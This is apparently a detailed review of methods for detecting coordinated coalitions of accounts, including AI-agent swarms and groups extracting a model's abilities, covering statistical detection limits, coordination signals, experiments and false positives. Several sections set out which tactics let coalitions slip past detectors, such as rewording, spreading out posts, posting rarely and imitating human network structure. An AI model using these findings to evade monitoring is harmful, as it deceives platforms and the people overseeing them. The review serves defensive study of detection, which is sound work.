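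Scores that are useless for judging one account can be strong evidence about 400 accounts together. Suppose investigators already suspect 400 accounts for an unrelated reason, such as a tip. If all 400 are members, their scores add up to 80 on average. The total for 400 independent ordinary accounts would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 20, the square root of 400. A total of 80 is therefore four standard deviations above zero (a z-score of 4), which ordinary accounts would reach by chance only about once in 30,000 tries.

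This works only because the investigators already had a list of accounts to test. Ten million accounts contain about 10<sup>1931</sup> different groups of 400, and a huge number of these have high totals by chance. Even in a population with no coalition, the 400 highest-scoring accounts would have a combined z-score of about 84, so the real coalition's score of 4 would not stand out. Adding up the scores of the whole population doesn't help either, because the coalition raises that total by only 80 and chance alone moves it by about 3,200.

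Donoho and Jin's *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) describes one statistical method for detecting whether a few unknown members of a large population have raised scores. The method checks whether there are more extreme scores than chance would produce, without needing to know whose they are. But it has a sharp detection boundary, which depends on how rare these members are and how much their scores are raised. Below that boundary, a large population with a hidden group looks the same as one without. Even above it, a positive result shows only that a group exists, not who is in it.

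*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports the same difficulty with groups of accounts that jointly question an AI model in order to copy its abilities. Khilar mixed simulated colluders into real chatbot conversations. As the colluders' share of accounts fell from 20% to 0.5%, the detector's success rate fell from 100% to zero. The true group, when scored as a group, still exceeded the alarm threshold at every size, so the detector failed because it no longer picked out the right accounts.

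Knowing some of the members changed this. When Khilar started the search from 30% of the colluders, it recovered 96–100% of the whole group. That result is optimistic, because the search was also given the group's size and used thresholds set with hindsight. But it suggests that a lucky find, like the stray refusals that exposed fox8, can help more than a better scoring method.

### The planted-clique problem

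Coordination detectors usually score pairs of accounts, because a weak similarity can show up across many pairs, and a group of 400 accounts contains 79,800 of them. The planted-clique problem is an idealised version of this search. Someone builds a network of *n* nodes by flipping a coin for each pair and linking the two nodes if it lands heads. They then secretly choose *k* nodes and link every pair among them, which makes those nodes a clique. The task is to tell whether the network contains a hidden clique and, if so, to find it.

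Random networks contain some cliques by chance. In a large network of *n* nodes, the biggest has about 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n* members, or about 47 for 10 million nodes. A larger hidden clique is detectable in principle, because checking every possible group would reveal one too big to be explained by chance, but there are about 10<sup>270</sup> groups of 47 to check.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The known efficient methods need a clique of roughly √*n* members, or about 3,200 in this example. If the clique has between 47 and the low thousands of members, the data contain enough information to identify it, but nobody knows a practical way to do so. Most specialists believe that no efficient method exists for cliques far smaller than √*n*, although they have not proved this.

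*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reviews a 2015 method that finds cliques of 0.61√*n*, or about 1,900 members among 10 million accounts, in time roughly proportional to the number of pairs. The paper's own method finds cliques as small as 0.33√*n*, or about 1,050 members. By the paper's formulas, this takes about 400 times as much work as the 2015 method, and finding a clique of 340 would take about a trillion times as much. These figures ignore constant factors and describe behaviour as *n* grows, so they are only a rough guide to real computing time. A coalition of 1,000 among 10 million accounts would be close to the limit of what the new method can find.

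### How real coordination networks differ

In the clique model, chance links half of all pairs. Real coordination networks are far sparser because most pairs of accounts never act on the same post or product, which helps the defender. If chance linked each pair independently with a probability of one in 1,000, the probability of a fully linked group of six appearing by chance among 10 million accounts would be less than one in 700,000.

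However, real coalition members don't all link to each other. *Recovering a Hidden Community Beyond the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2015) studies groups whose members are more likely than other accounts to be linked. It still finds cases where the group can be identified in principle but no efficient method is known. When a network has very few links, each account also provides little evidence. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (Wu and Xu, 2018) gives the exact limit for a network divided into two equal camps. If accounts average ten links each, the camps are detectable only if, on average, more than about 6.6 of those links are within an account's own camp. A small coalition is harder to detect than a camp that includes half the accounts.

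Independence is also a poor assumption. Friends, colleagues and supporters of the same football club form tight clusters, so groups of six linked accounts are common.

Iannucci and colleagues use a more realistic model. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, they calculate how surprising the timing would be if the two were independent, and convert this into a score that averages zero for independent pairs. The signal strength is the average score among coordinating pairs. For a group of 1,000 among 10 million accounts, their formulas give two limits, about 0.14 and 3.2.

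When the signal is below 0.14, no test is reliable, because any test's probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at least 0.34. Above 3.2, efficient tests work. In between, detection is mostly possible in principle, but the efficient tests analysed in the paper fail. At a signal of 0.14, about 7% of member pairs in the paper's model reach a level of synchrony that 5% of independent pairs reach by chance. At 3.2, about half of member pairs reach it.

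The 26 real operations had an average signal of 0.73 when Iannucci and colleagues allowed for each account's daily habits, and 3.43 under their crudest definition of chance. By the stricter measure, a coalition of 1,000 with a typical signal would fall well inside the gap if it hid among 10 million accounts. The comparison is rough, because the real operations came from much smaller datasets. Narrowing the search should help. If investigators can limit it to 100,000 accounts that still include the whole coalition, such as everyone who reviewed a certain type of product, the formula's upper limit falls from 3.2 to about 0.14 and the base rate rises a hundredfold.

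Combining different kinds of evidence, such as shared links, hashtags and reposts, should also help. In theory, seven independent kinds with equally strong signals would lower both limits by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. The benefit was smaller in the real operations, because a typical pair could be tested on only 1.34 of the seven kinds and different members took part in different activities.

The formulas assume a single uniform group of known size, independent scores and a test for every pair. If some pairs are untested, the limits for efficient tests are too cautious, so a group that seems undetectable may be detectable. Correlated scores can produce convincing groups where there is no operation. Iannucci and colleagues found groups denser than chance would produce in almost every network, including those where their methods failed to recover the operation.

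### Four properties of programmable agents

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, that AI-driven manipulation is fundamentally difficult to detect. They give four reasons: agents write like people (indistinguishability), their effects outlast them (persistence), those effects depend on the topic (contextuality), and an operator can adjust the agents' number, timing and style (configurability).

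Their evidence comes from a simulation in which 80 agents argued against the majority view among 200 simulated users for 50 rounds. Compared with runs without the agents, opposition to capitalism rose by 33.2 percentage points and opposition to abortion by 12.5, but opposition to feminism by only 0.5. Like the earlier simulations, this one shows only that language models can change the opinions that other language models express. It does not measure how hard the agents were to detect, because He and colleagues ran no detector.

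Group-level methods are best at overcoming indistinguishability, because two accounts can each write like a person and still repeatedly support the same obscure posts. He et al. accept this and recommend looking for synchronised posting, unusual network clusters and abrupt shifts in collective opinion. These methods lose their advantage only if the group also behaves like an ordinary group.

Agents' influence on opinion can last after they leave, which limits what detection can achieve more than it prevents detection. When the agents in the abortion debate withdrew after round 10, opposition ended up only 1 point above the level without agents. When they withdrew after round 30, it stayed 5.5 points above that level. He et al. conclude that agents could change opinion and leave before anyone notices, with "no traceable presence". But a platform that keeps its logs can still analyse accounts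 that have gone silent, and may identify the coalition months later, when a ban can no longer undo the effect.

The size of the lasting effect is also uncertain. He and colleagues describe the effect of agents that left after round 30 as statistically equivalent to that of agents that stayed throughout, yet agents that stayed produced a 12.5-point shift in the main experiment.

Normal activity differs between topics, so an alarm threshold tuned on one topic may fail on another. A defender can partly solve this by comparing accounts with others active in the same discussion. This requires enough ordinary activity for a baseline, which a small wiki or a niche product category may not have.

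The hardest problem is that an operator can configure a coalition in different ways. A few very active agents can have the same effect as many moderately active ones, so no fixed pattern identifies a coalition. The operator can also reduce whatever signal a detector uses. Group-level methods can still work only if reducing that signal also makes the coalition less effective.

### Must an effective group leave a trace?

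There is a good argument that coordination leaves a detectable trace. A coalition achieves more than the same number of unconnected users because its members direct their efforts at the same targets. Their actions are therefore statistically dependent, so knowing what one member promotes helps predict what another will promote. Agents that vary their wording and posting times still have to converge on something, as the campaign agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation did even without knowing who their teammates were. Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for the "imperfect fingerprints" of coordination, although they expect attackers to train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements.

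According to Khilar's study, detecting a coalition depends on whether it stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users. Suppose a sincere group that behaves exactly like the coalition appears in half of all weeks, and the platform tolerates a false alarm in 1% of weeks. No test can then catch the coalition in more than 2% of weeks. This is a realistic concern, because groups of accounts running a legitimate test of an AI model triggered one of Khilar's detectors about as often as colluders did.

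If the coalition behaves even slightly differently from ordinary groups, however, evidence accumulates for as long as the campaign continues. Halving the weekly evidence only doubles the average time to detection. By the same reasoning, the amount of extra activity a coalition can hide grows only with the square root of its total activity. In one of Khilar's examples, accounts send about 19,700 queries over twelve weeks. Among that many queries, ordinary users would make about 290 of the kind the coalition wants, and the coalition can add only about 51 more before a monitor is likely to notice. If the accounts sent four times as many queries, the coalition could hide only twice as many extra ones. This calculation assumes that the monitor knows which accounts to watch, which a defender usually doesn't.

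Campaigns in Khilar's experiments were also less effective when they hid. Those that escaped every detector gained at most 42% as much as one that was easy to detect. This supports the idea of a trade-off between stealth and effect, but the experiments used one small model, one mathematics test and two runs, in a setting quite unlike a social network.

For influence campaigns, the trade-off is less clear. In the simulation by He and colleagues, 5 or 20 agents among 200 users had no detectable effect, and an effect appeared only with 40. This suggests that a coalition needs so many members that it becomes conspicuous. But in another test, a single agent whose posts reached all 50 users raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9%. A coalition that gets the recommendation system to amplify its posts may therefore need very few accounts, which would leave little coordination to detect.

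A group's trace can also be too faint to use. Ghanem derives a rate of covert communication below which a detector that uses only outward behaviour does no better than guessing. The result is about hidden messages and doesn't directly cover tacit coordination, but the limits on detecting hidden groups lead to a similar conclusion.

Whether a coalition can hide among ordinary groups probably depends on its goal. Agents promoting a bad product have to rate it higher than real buyers would, so their behaviour must differ from that of honest customers. But agents promoting a candidate can, in principle, do exactly what her sincere supporters do. The accounts' public behaviour may then show that they act together, but not whether people or agents operate them.

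## Which signals can reveal coordination

Two accounts might post the same sentence, share the same links, become active in the same minutes or run on the same computer. Any of these can happen innocently, and a defender has to choose which similarities to measure. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of online deception, the central assumption behind methods that compare accounts is that legitimate users behave somewhat differently from one another. Members of a coalition can therefore be detected only through behaviour in which they resemble each other more than legitimate users do.

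### Building a coordination network

Many current methods follow a recipe that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. It produces a coordination network, a graph whose nodes are accounts and whose weighted edges measure how unusually alike two accounts behave. The main steps are these:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a recorded behaviour that independent users would rarely share, such as posting the same picture.
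2. Count how often each pair of accounts matches on that trace.
3. Normalise the counts, so that very active accounts and very popular content don't dominate.
4. Keep only the strongest ties.
5. Look for clusters among the accounts that are still tied together.

In one of five case studies, the team applied the method to pictures about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. They summarised each picture by its colours, so that slightly altered copies could still match, and ignored accounts that had posted fewer than five pictures. After they kept only the strongest 1% of ties between accounts, three clusters contained 315 of the 2,945 accounts. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them.

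Such clusters show that accounts act alike, but not why. During the 2018 US midterms, the team also looked for accounts that posted the same hashtags in the same order on the same day. The largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts, all tweeting in favour of gun control through an app called Backfire Trump, which posted on its users' behalf. The team had bot scores for three of the case studies, and in two of them most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so a detector that judges accounts one at a time would have missed them.

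Normalisation matters more than it may seem. *TeleTwin*, the work of Despoina Antonakaki and Sotiris Ioannidis, uses a simple formula for channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. The weight of the tie between channels *i* and *j* is

w<sub>ij</sub> = c<sub>ij</sub> / √(n<sub>i</sub> n<sub>j</sub>)

where c<sub>ij</sub> is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n<sub>i</sub> and n<sub>j</sub> are the numbers of original posts by each channel. The table works this out over two weeks. The news channels are made up and post 100 times a day. The campaign channels publish ten ordinary posts a day plus either four or one for the campaign, and each campaign post matches one from the partner channel.

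| | Two busy news channels | Two campaign channels, four campaign posts a day | Two campaign channels, one campaign post a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts per channel | 1,400 | 196 | 154 |
| Matching pairs | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Weight of the tie | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

A raw count of similar posts makes the news channels look more suspicious than either pair of campaign channels, because the news channels cover the same events. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had this problem in their first tests. Dividing the count by the volume of posts makes the tie between the more active campaign channels almost six times as strong as the tie between the news channels. The tie between the quieter campaign channels is only slightly stronger than the news channels' tie after this adjustment.

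Pacheco and colleagues also adjusted for the popularity of messages in some of their case studies, so two accounts that repost the same obscure message get a stronger tie than two that repost the same viral one.

The fourth step involves deciding how many ties to keep. A rule such as "keep the top 1%" always leaves some accounts, even if nobody is coordinating, so an account that remains is not necessarily part of a coordinated group. The choice of what to cut also affects accuracy. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) compared dropping weak ties with dropping accounts that are not central, meaning those without ties to many other well-connected accounts. Cutting by centrality raised F1 by 0.17 on average across known Twitter operations. This gain makes sense if each member resembles most of the group, but it would probably be smaller for a loose coalition in which each member overlaps with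 only a few others.

### Eight signals

The recipe works with almost any trace. These are the main candidates.

| Signal | What it measures | Who can see it | Ordinary behaviour that imitates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | The same wording within a short time | Anyone who can read the posts | Share buttons, petitions, copy from news agencies |
| Shared links | The same web address or site within a short time | Anyone who can read the posts | Breaking news, outlets promoting their own articles |
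| Synchrony | Posting in the same minutes more often than activity levels predict | Anyone with exact timestamps | Live events, scheduled posts |
| Lexical similarity | Overlap in words and short phrases | Anyone who can read the posts | Reports of one event that use the same names |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning, even across languages | Anyone who can read the posts and run a language model on them | Outlets that relay the same sources, supporters with the same opinion |
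| Action history | The sequence in which an account posts, comments, replies and waits | Anyone, for public actions; only the platform, for views and clicks | People who post a lot and rarely reply |
| Network position over time | Whom an account reposts or follows, and how this changes | Partly public; complete only for the platform | New fans gathering around an event or a person |
| Account, device and hosting data | Registration details, devices, internet addresses, computing providers | Mostly the platform; names are public | Households, universities, agencies that manage clients' accounts |

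Outside researchers mostly test signals based on text, links and timing, because these need only public posts.

### Campaigns planted among real Telegram channels

*TeleTwin* provides the clearest comparison of these public signals, in an experiment where Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted campaigns in real data. The data came from 195 public Telegram channels, posting in English and Russian, that had covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. Antonakaki and Ioannidis added synthetic channels to copies of this data and published nothing on Telegram itself. They therefore knew which channels belonged to the campaigns, and the surrounding posts were not simulated by a language model.

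A typical campaign had ten channels, each imitating the style of a real channel. The language model Qwen2.5-72B wrote each channel's ordinary posts in response to the day's headlines. The campaign posts promoted a fictional story, such as a claim that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys. The researchers used 20 configurations, which varied the wording, timing, language, number of channels, links, background news and pace. They generated each campaign three times.

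Five detectors then gave every channel a suspicion score, each based on a different signal: identical text, shared links, synchronised posting, similar wording or similar meaning. The semantic detector converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted two posts as a match if their lists were close enough and they appeared within six hours of each other.

The researchers' main measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary channel. An AUC of 1.00 means every campaign channel outranks every ordinary one, and 0.50 is no better than chance. The table's last column instead gives the share of campaign channels among the ten that the semantic detector ranked highest.

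| Campaign of ten channels | Identical text | Links | Synchrony | Lexical | Semantic | Semantic, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together, shared link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together, no link | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours, no link | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| As above, but a vague story with no distinctive names | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
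| As above, one campaign post a day instead of four | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Vague story in each channel's own voice, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The detectors for identical text, links and synchrony each depend on a single cue and are useless without it. An AUC of 0.41 is slightly worse than chance, probably because real channels sometimes copy each other's text, so a campaign that never does looks slightly less suspicious than average.

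Lexical similarity remains partly useful as a signal after rewording, especially when the story includes a rare name that every channel has to mention. It is weaker for small groups (0.63 with five channels) and was weaker during the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war (0.81), when everyone was writing about the same events.

Semantic similarity detected every campaign that posted four times a day. It worked equally well when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, because the detector represents both languages in the same way. A coalition has to repeat its message less to escape detection, which helps defenders.

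With one post a day, detection is much less useful than the AUC of 0.94 implies. On average, about 12 of the 195 ordinary channels rank above a campaign channel, enough to fill the top ten. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find one campaign channel on average, or one in every three such checks if each channel told the story in its own voice. AUC doesn't show this because it gives equal weight to every comparison, including those with the many harmless channels ranked too low for an analyst to check. It also doesn't account for the base rate of campaign channels, which would be far lower on a large platform than in this experiment.

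The tie weights explain why the slower campaign goes undetected. *TeleTwin* scores each channel by summing its five strongest ties. With the weights worked out earlier, a campaign channel scores about 1.4 at four posts a day and 0.45 at one. In a calm week in July, the median real channel scored 0.14 and one in ten scored above 0.44. About one in ten ordinary channels is therefore as repetitive as those in the slower campaign. Watching for longer would not raise the campaign's score, because matches and total posts would grow in proportion.

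### Whose channels get flagged by mistake

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the campaign channels, then counted the ordinary channels it flagged. For campaigns with four posts a day, the semantic detector flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels. For the quiet campaign written in the channels' own voices, it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 ordinary channels for every eight campaign channels it caught, a precision of roughly 20%.

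The error rate varied widely by type of channel. The detector flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% of channels that aggregate open-source intelligence and 27% of channels aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same agencies or echo the same state media resemble each other, and the detector cannot distinguish that similarity from a campaign.

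The lexical detector affected a different group more. During the war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) but only 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, these rates are rough, but they suggest that correcting for one known bias won't fix the problem, because the affected group changes with the signal and the news. A platform would have to measure each detector's errors by community, and repeat this when circumstances change.

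The experiment may have made detection easier than it is in practice, because the campaign channels were new, whereas real operations often use aged accounts, and none of the campaigns adapted to the detectors. But the five detectors used only text, links and timing, and not action history, changes in the network or technical records. Their failure on quiet campaigns therefore does not show that a platform using all its data would also fail.

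### Coordination on video platforms

A signal that works on one platform can be useless on another. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, built coordination networks from 793,000 videos that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024 about the US presidential election.

Identical hashtag sequences exposed a group of 68 accounts that posted within five minutes of each other in August. Their usernames began with the same candidate's name, and their videos had the same watermark. More than a third of the videos used synthetic voices. Shared web domains exposed another group, which grew from 16 accounts in August to 33 in September and sent viewers to a page promoting a film about a different candidate. Synchronised posting revealed more of that group's accounts, including some that posted no links, as well as groups selling merchandise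 to both parties' supporters.

Several other signals led nowhere, and the reasons are instructive:

- Transcripts of the videos matched constantly, because people reuse the same clips of rallies and speeches.
- Comments matched because people were reacting to the same video.
- Duets and stitches, two ways of combining one's own video with someone else's, are simply how many TikTok users respond to famous people.
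- Video replies led to a cluster of committed partisans who argued with their opponents and showed no sign of coordination.

Text similarity was the best signal on Telegram but failed on TikTok, mainly because ordinary users behave differently on the two platforms. TikTok users commonly quote other people's speech, so similar transcripts are weak evidence of coordination. The TikTok study also accepted looser text matches than *TeleTwin* did, although the two used different language models, so their similarity scores are not directly comparable.

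Luceri and colleagues had no ground truth, so they confirmed the clusters by inspecting them. The evidence for the largest clusters is convincing, but their operators named dozens of accounts after the same candidate. The study is therefore good evidence that old signals still catch careless campaigns on a new platform, but weak evidence about careful ones. TikTok appeared to have removed only a small fraction of the accounts, even though the campaigns were careless.

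### Following a campaign across platforms

A coalition that divides its work between platforms may look small on each one. To connect the parts, a defender needs a signal that takes the same form on every platform. Cinus, Luceri, Minici and Ferrara (2024) used links in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*. They collected posts about the US election from X, Facebook and Telegram in May and June 2024, kept accounts that had shared at least ten different links, and ignored very common and very rare links. They then connected accounts that shared unusually similar sets of links, both within and between platforms. They compared texts only within each platform, because Telegram messages and length-limited X posts differ too much in form.

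Most cross-platform ties were between Telegram and X, while the coordinated Facebook accounts were largely separate. The coordinated Telegram channels made up about 1% of the channels observed but posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated sites. None had a declared connection to a media organisation.

On Facebook, the text detector flagged 16 accounts, all belonging to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American news network that was promoting its own material. The detector was right that the accounts were coordinated, but it is not inauthentic for an outlet's pages to post the same stories. A platform that acted on this result automatically would have punished a news organisation for normal activity.

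Link and text signals also picked out almost entirely different accounts. The overlap was 1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and zero on Facebook. Cinus and colleagues take this as a sign that different networks use different tactics, so a defender needs both signals. That may be right, but the overlap would also be low if each signal mostly produced its own false positives. Agreement between signals is more reassuring, as on TikTok, where 38.2% of the accounts in one synchronised cluster had also been detected through their hashtags.

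Links are an unreliable signal for detecting coordination across platforms, because a campaign can operate without them. *Beyond Disinformation* describes an alternative, a classifier for coordinated campaigns on Twitter and Reddit that combines the timing of posts with their content. Semantic similarity might also help, since it already works across languages, but it would have to handle the differences in form that deterred Cinus and colleagues.

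### Actions, relationships and technical records

An account's actions may be harder to disguise than its writing. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. They described each user by a policy, meaning how likely the user is to start a thread, comment, reply or wait after a particular kind of response from others.

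A classifier based on these policies reached a macro-F1 of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for one based on text. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for trolls and for ordinary users, so the score for trolls was at least about 90%. The advantage was largest for new accounts. After three actions, the best policy-based method scored 91.4% and the text-based one 74.2%. The trolls tended to open several threads in quick succession, while ordinary newcomers usually began by joining existing discussions.

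The classifier judges accounts one at a time, so it does not detect coordination by itself. But similar policies across accounts could be a sign of coordination. Of the 99 trolls, 50 mostly started threads and 31 mostly wrote top-level comments. The other 18 behaved more like ordinary users, though they still started threads about seven times as often as ordinary users did.

Schneider and colleagues also replaced 40% of the recorded actions with random ones, and the most robust method still scored 90.9%. This shows that the signal survives missing or scrambled data, but it is a poor test of evasion because an agent trying to blend in would copy ordinary users' habits rather than act at random. The trolls were also active between 2015 and 2018, and AI agents may not share their habits.

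Relationships between accounts can also be evidence of coordination. In the simulated campaign by Orlando and colleagues, agents that knew only their goal still reposted each other, so a leaderless group may be recognisable by whom it supports. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) tested several ways of building networks of related accounts on Twitter operations attributed to Iran and China. The method that tracked changes over time consistently outperformed those that combined everything into one static network.

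Outsiders see only part of these relationships. If Anna reposted a message and Ben reposted it after seeing it on Anna's page, Twitter's data for researchers showed both as reposting the original author, and only Twitter knew which post Ben had seen. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* therefore estimates the real chain from who followed whom.

Some public account data can reveal coordination. On Twitter, a user could change an account's name but not its identification number. Pacheco and colleagues used these fixed numbers to find 7,879 accounts that had shared names with others. Six of them had rotated seven names between them, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents. Sharing names is suspicious in itself, because unconnected people rarely take turns using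 a name. Other account details are weaker evidence. On TikTok, 21 of the 68 accounts in one cluster had automatically generated names, but anyone who never chose a name might have one too.

Device and hosting data can reveal that a thousand agents' accounts connect from the same few machines, even if the agents reword their posts. But students in a dormitory can also share an internet address, and an agency may legitimately run accounts for forty restaurants from one office. The signal may be missing altogether from a decentralised coalition whose agents run on different people's computers. None of the studies discussed here could test this signal, because platforms keep these records private for good reasons.

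### AI-written text as group evidence

Detectors of AI-written text are unreliable on single short posts, but they may be more useful when applied to many posts. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (PLOS ONE, November 2026), Grimme combined detector results across users, time windows and topics to look for what he calls micro-campaigns.

Weak evidence is easier to pool here than across unknown accounts, because the posts are known to belong to one user. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts and its errors are independent, it has about a one in 3,000 chance of flagging at least six of a person's 20 posts.

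Grimme generated messages with GPT, inserted them into streams of real ones and compared several detectors. RoBERTa, a language model often trained to classify text, performed best. The combined method recovered clear patterns in the synthetic campaigns. Grimme then applied it to data from the 2024 US election and found increasing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics.

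The synthetic results are the stronger part of the study, because the election data had no ground truth. It is also doubtful that the detector's errors are independent in practice, since someone who writes formal English, or uses a chatbot to correct their grammar, may trigger it with every post. A rise in AI-written posts about a topic could also mean that more ordinary people are using AI. Cinus and colleagues found that on Facebook in 2024, ordinary accounts posted more AI-written content than coordinated ones did, while on Telegram coordinated accounts posted more. AI-written text is therefore best used as supporting evidence about a group that another signal has already identified.

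### Detectors that learn, and tactics they have not seen

Newer detectors learn what to look for from labelled examples, whereas a person has to choose the signals described so far. Many are graph neural networks, which classify an account partly by the accounts around it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes several that also use language models. One, FraudSquad, targets AI-written spam reviews. A language model turns each review's text into numbers, and a graph network then looks for anomalies in the pattern of posting. This suits marketplaces, where a fake review may read well but be part of an odd pattern of buyers and products.

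Such a detector may lose accuracy when a coalition behaves unlike the examples. As *TeleTwin* notes, an earlier study called BotSim found that bot detectors trained on traditional data lose accuracy against a simulated botnet run by language models. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* that such bots imitate individual people well but form unnatural social networks, which makes them vulnerable to graph-based detection. They then built a botnet that also learns to imitate human network structure, and both text-based and graph-based detectors did substantially worse against it. They tested only existing detectors and one simulated botnet, so a detector trained on such networks might recover some of the loss.

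Combining signals helps to some extent. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, a classifier trained on several traces, such as shared reposts and links, generalised better from one campaign to another, though it did not improve on every campaign. If a new campaign avoids leaving one trace, the classifier can still use the others.

*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) presents a statistical method that doesn't need labelled examples. It looks for groups of accounts that push particular narratives and also show warning signs, or "flags", which an analyst can define. The method is meant for analysts who see only part of the data and face a previously unseen campaign. In simulations, it improved detection under a wide range of conditions, including different shares of campaign activity in the data. Because the method relies on the analyst's flags, a poor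 guess about what a coalition looks like will lead to errors in the results.

Work from late 2026 addresses unfamiliar tactics directly. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) describes detectors that train against simulated operators, which vary the emotion, type and timing of their posts, and compares detectors across different real actors. But simulated operators are only as realistic as their designers can make them, and the real campaigns available for training were mostly run by people and simple bots. *MoltGraph* (2026) provides more relevant data for detecting coordinated agents by tracking activity over time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A detector trained on that data would still be hard to transfer to ordinary platforms, because the innocent accounts on Moltbook are supposed to be agents too.

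## Testing whether apparent coordination exceeds chance

If two accounts share many links, phrases or posting times, an investigator still needs to know how much they would have shared without coordinating. The answer depends on a null model, which describes what the data would look like without coordination. A statistical test then measures how far the real data depart from that model. Finding a null model that resembles ordinary people's behaviour is usually harder than the calculation, and a poor one can make uncoordinated users, such as a crowd of football fans, look like a botnet.

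### A permutation test on two accounts

Suppose an investigator divides about six weeks into 1,000 windows of one hour each. Accounts A and B were each active in 50 windows, and 12 of those windows were the same. If B's activity has nothing to do with A's, each of A's windows has a 5% chance of also being one of B's, so the two should share 2.5 on average. A permutation test finds out how often chance would produce 12:

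1. Count the shared windows in the real data, here 12.
2. Leave A's activity alone and scatter B's 50 active windows at random over the 1,000. This breaks any connection between the accounts but keeps each one exactly as active as it was.
3. Count the shared windows again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 2,000.
5. Calculate the p-value, the probability of a result at least this high under the null model. If *k* of the 2,000 shuffles reach 12, then p = (*k* + 1) / 2,001.

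With 2,000 shuffles, p cannot fall below 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, even if no shuffle reaches 12. The number of shuffles therefore limits how strong the evidence can look. In this simple case, a formula gives the exact probability, about 1 in 530,000. The shuffle test would almost certainly return its minimum value, as it would for a much less remarkable coincidence.

The probability also depends on the null model. Suppose each account had a 5% chance of being active in every window, instead of being active in exactly 50. The two would still share 2.5 windows on average, but the probability of sharing at least 12 would be roughly 1 in 80,000, more than six times the probability from shuffling, because both accounts would sometimes be busier than usual. Both models are reasonable definitions of chance, but shuffling is better here because the investigator knows how active each account was.

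### Fifty million pairs

A set of 10,000 accounts contains about 50 million pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 80,000 chance of sharing at least 12 windows, about 600 pairs will do so by chance. Under the stricter null model, which puts the odds at 1 in 530,000, about 94 will. This is the problem of multiple comparisons. An investigator who finds A and B by searching all the pairs would be wrong to quote odds of 1 in 530,000, because those odds hold only for two accounts chosen in advance.

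The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of comparisons. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5% across 50 million pairs, the investigator should flag only pairs with a p-value below about one in a billion. In this example, that raises the threshold from 12 shared windows to 16. A permutation test would need about a billion shuffles per pair to produce a p-value that small, so large searches usually rely on formulas or approximations.

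The correction also discards pairs of real coalition members that share 12 to 15 windows. A more forgiving approach controls the false discovery rate, the share of flagged pairs that are false. Suppose a coalition has 30 accounts, and all 435 pairs among them share at least 12 windows. If the investigator flags every pair that shares at least 12, the list contains those 435 and about 94 that reached the threshold by chance, so about 18% of the list is wrong. That may be acceptable if an analyst will check the list, but not if accounts are banned automatically.

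If ordinary accounts act independently, pairs that match by chance will also be scattered across the population, so thirty accounts that all match each other would stand out.

An analyst who tries windows of an hour, six hours and a day, with four signals each, has made twelve comparisons, even if the report includes only the most striking one. One way to guard against chance findings is to choose the settings on the first half of the data and run the test once on the second half.

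### News events, fandoms and protests

Real users react to the same things at the same time. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 accounts belong to football fans who have never been in contact, and 20 of the 1,000 windows fall during matches. Each fan is active in 12 of the match windows and 38 of the others, all chosen at random. Two fans then share 8.7 windows on average, and 4.5% of pairs share at least 12. That makes about 5,600 suspicious pairs, compared with 94 in the whole population when everyone acted independently. The pairs form a dense cluster in which a typical fan matches 22 others, so looking for clusters no longer helps. About a dozen pairs pass even the strict threshold of 16.

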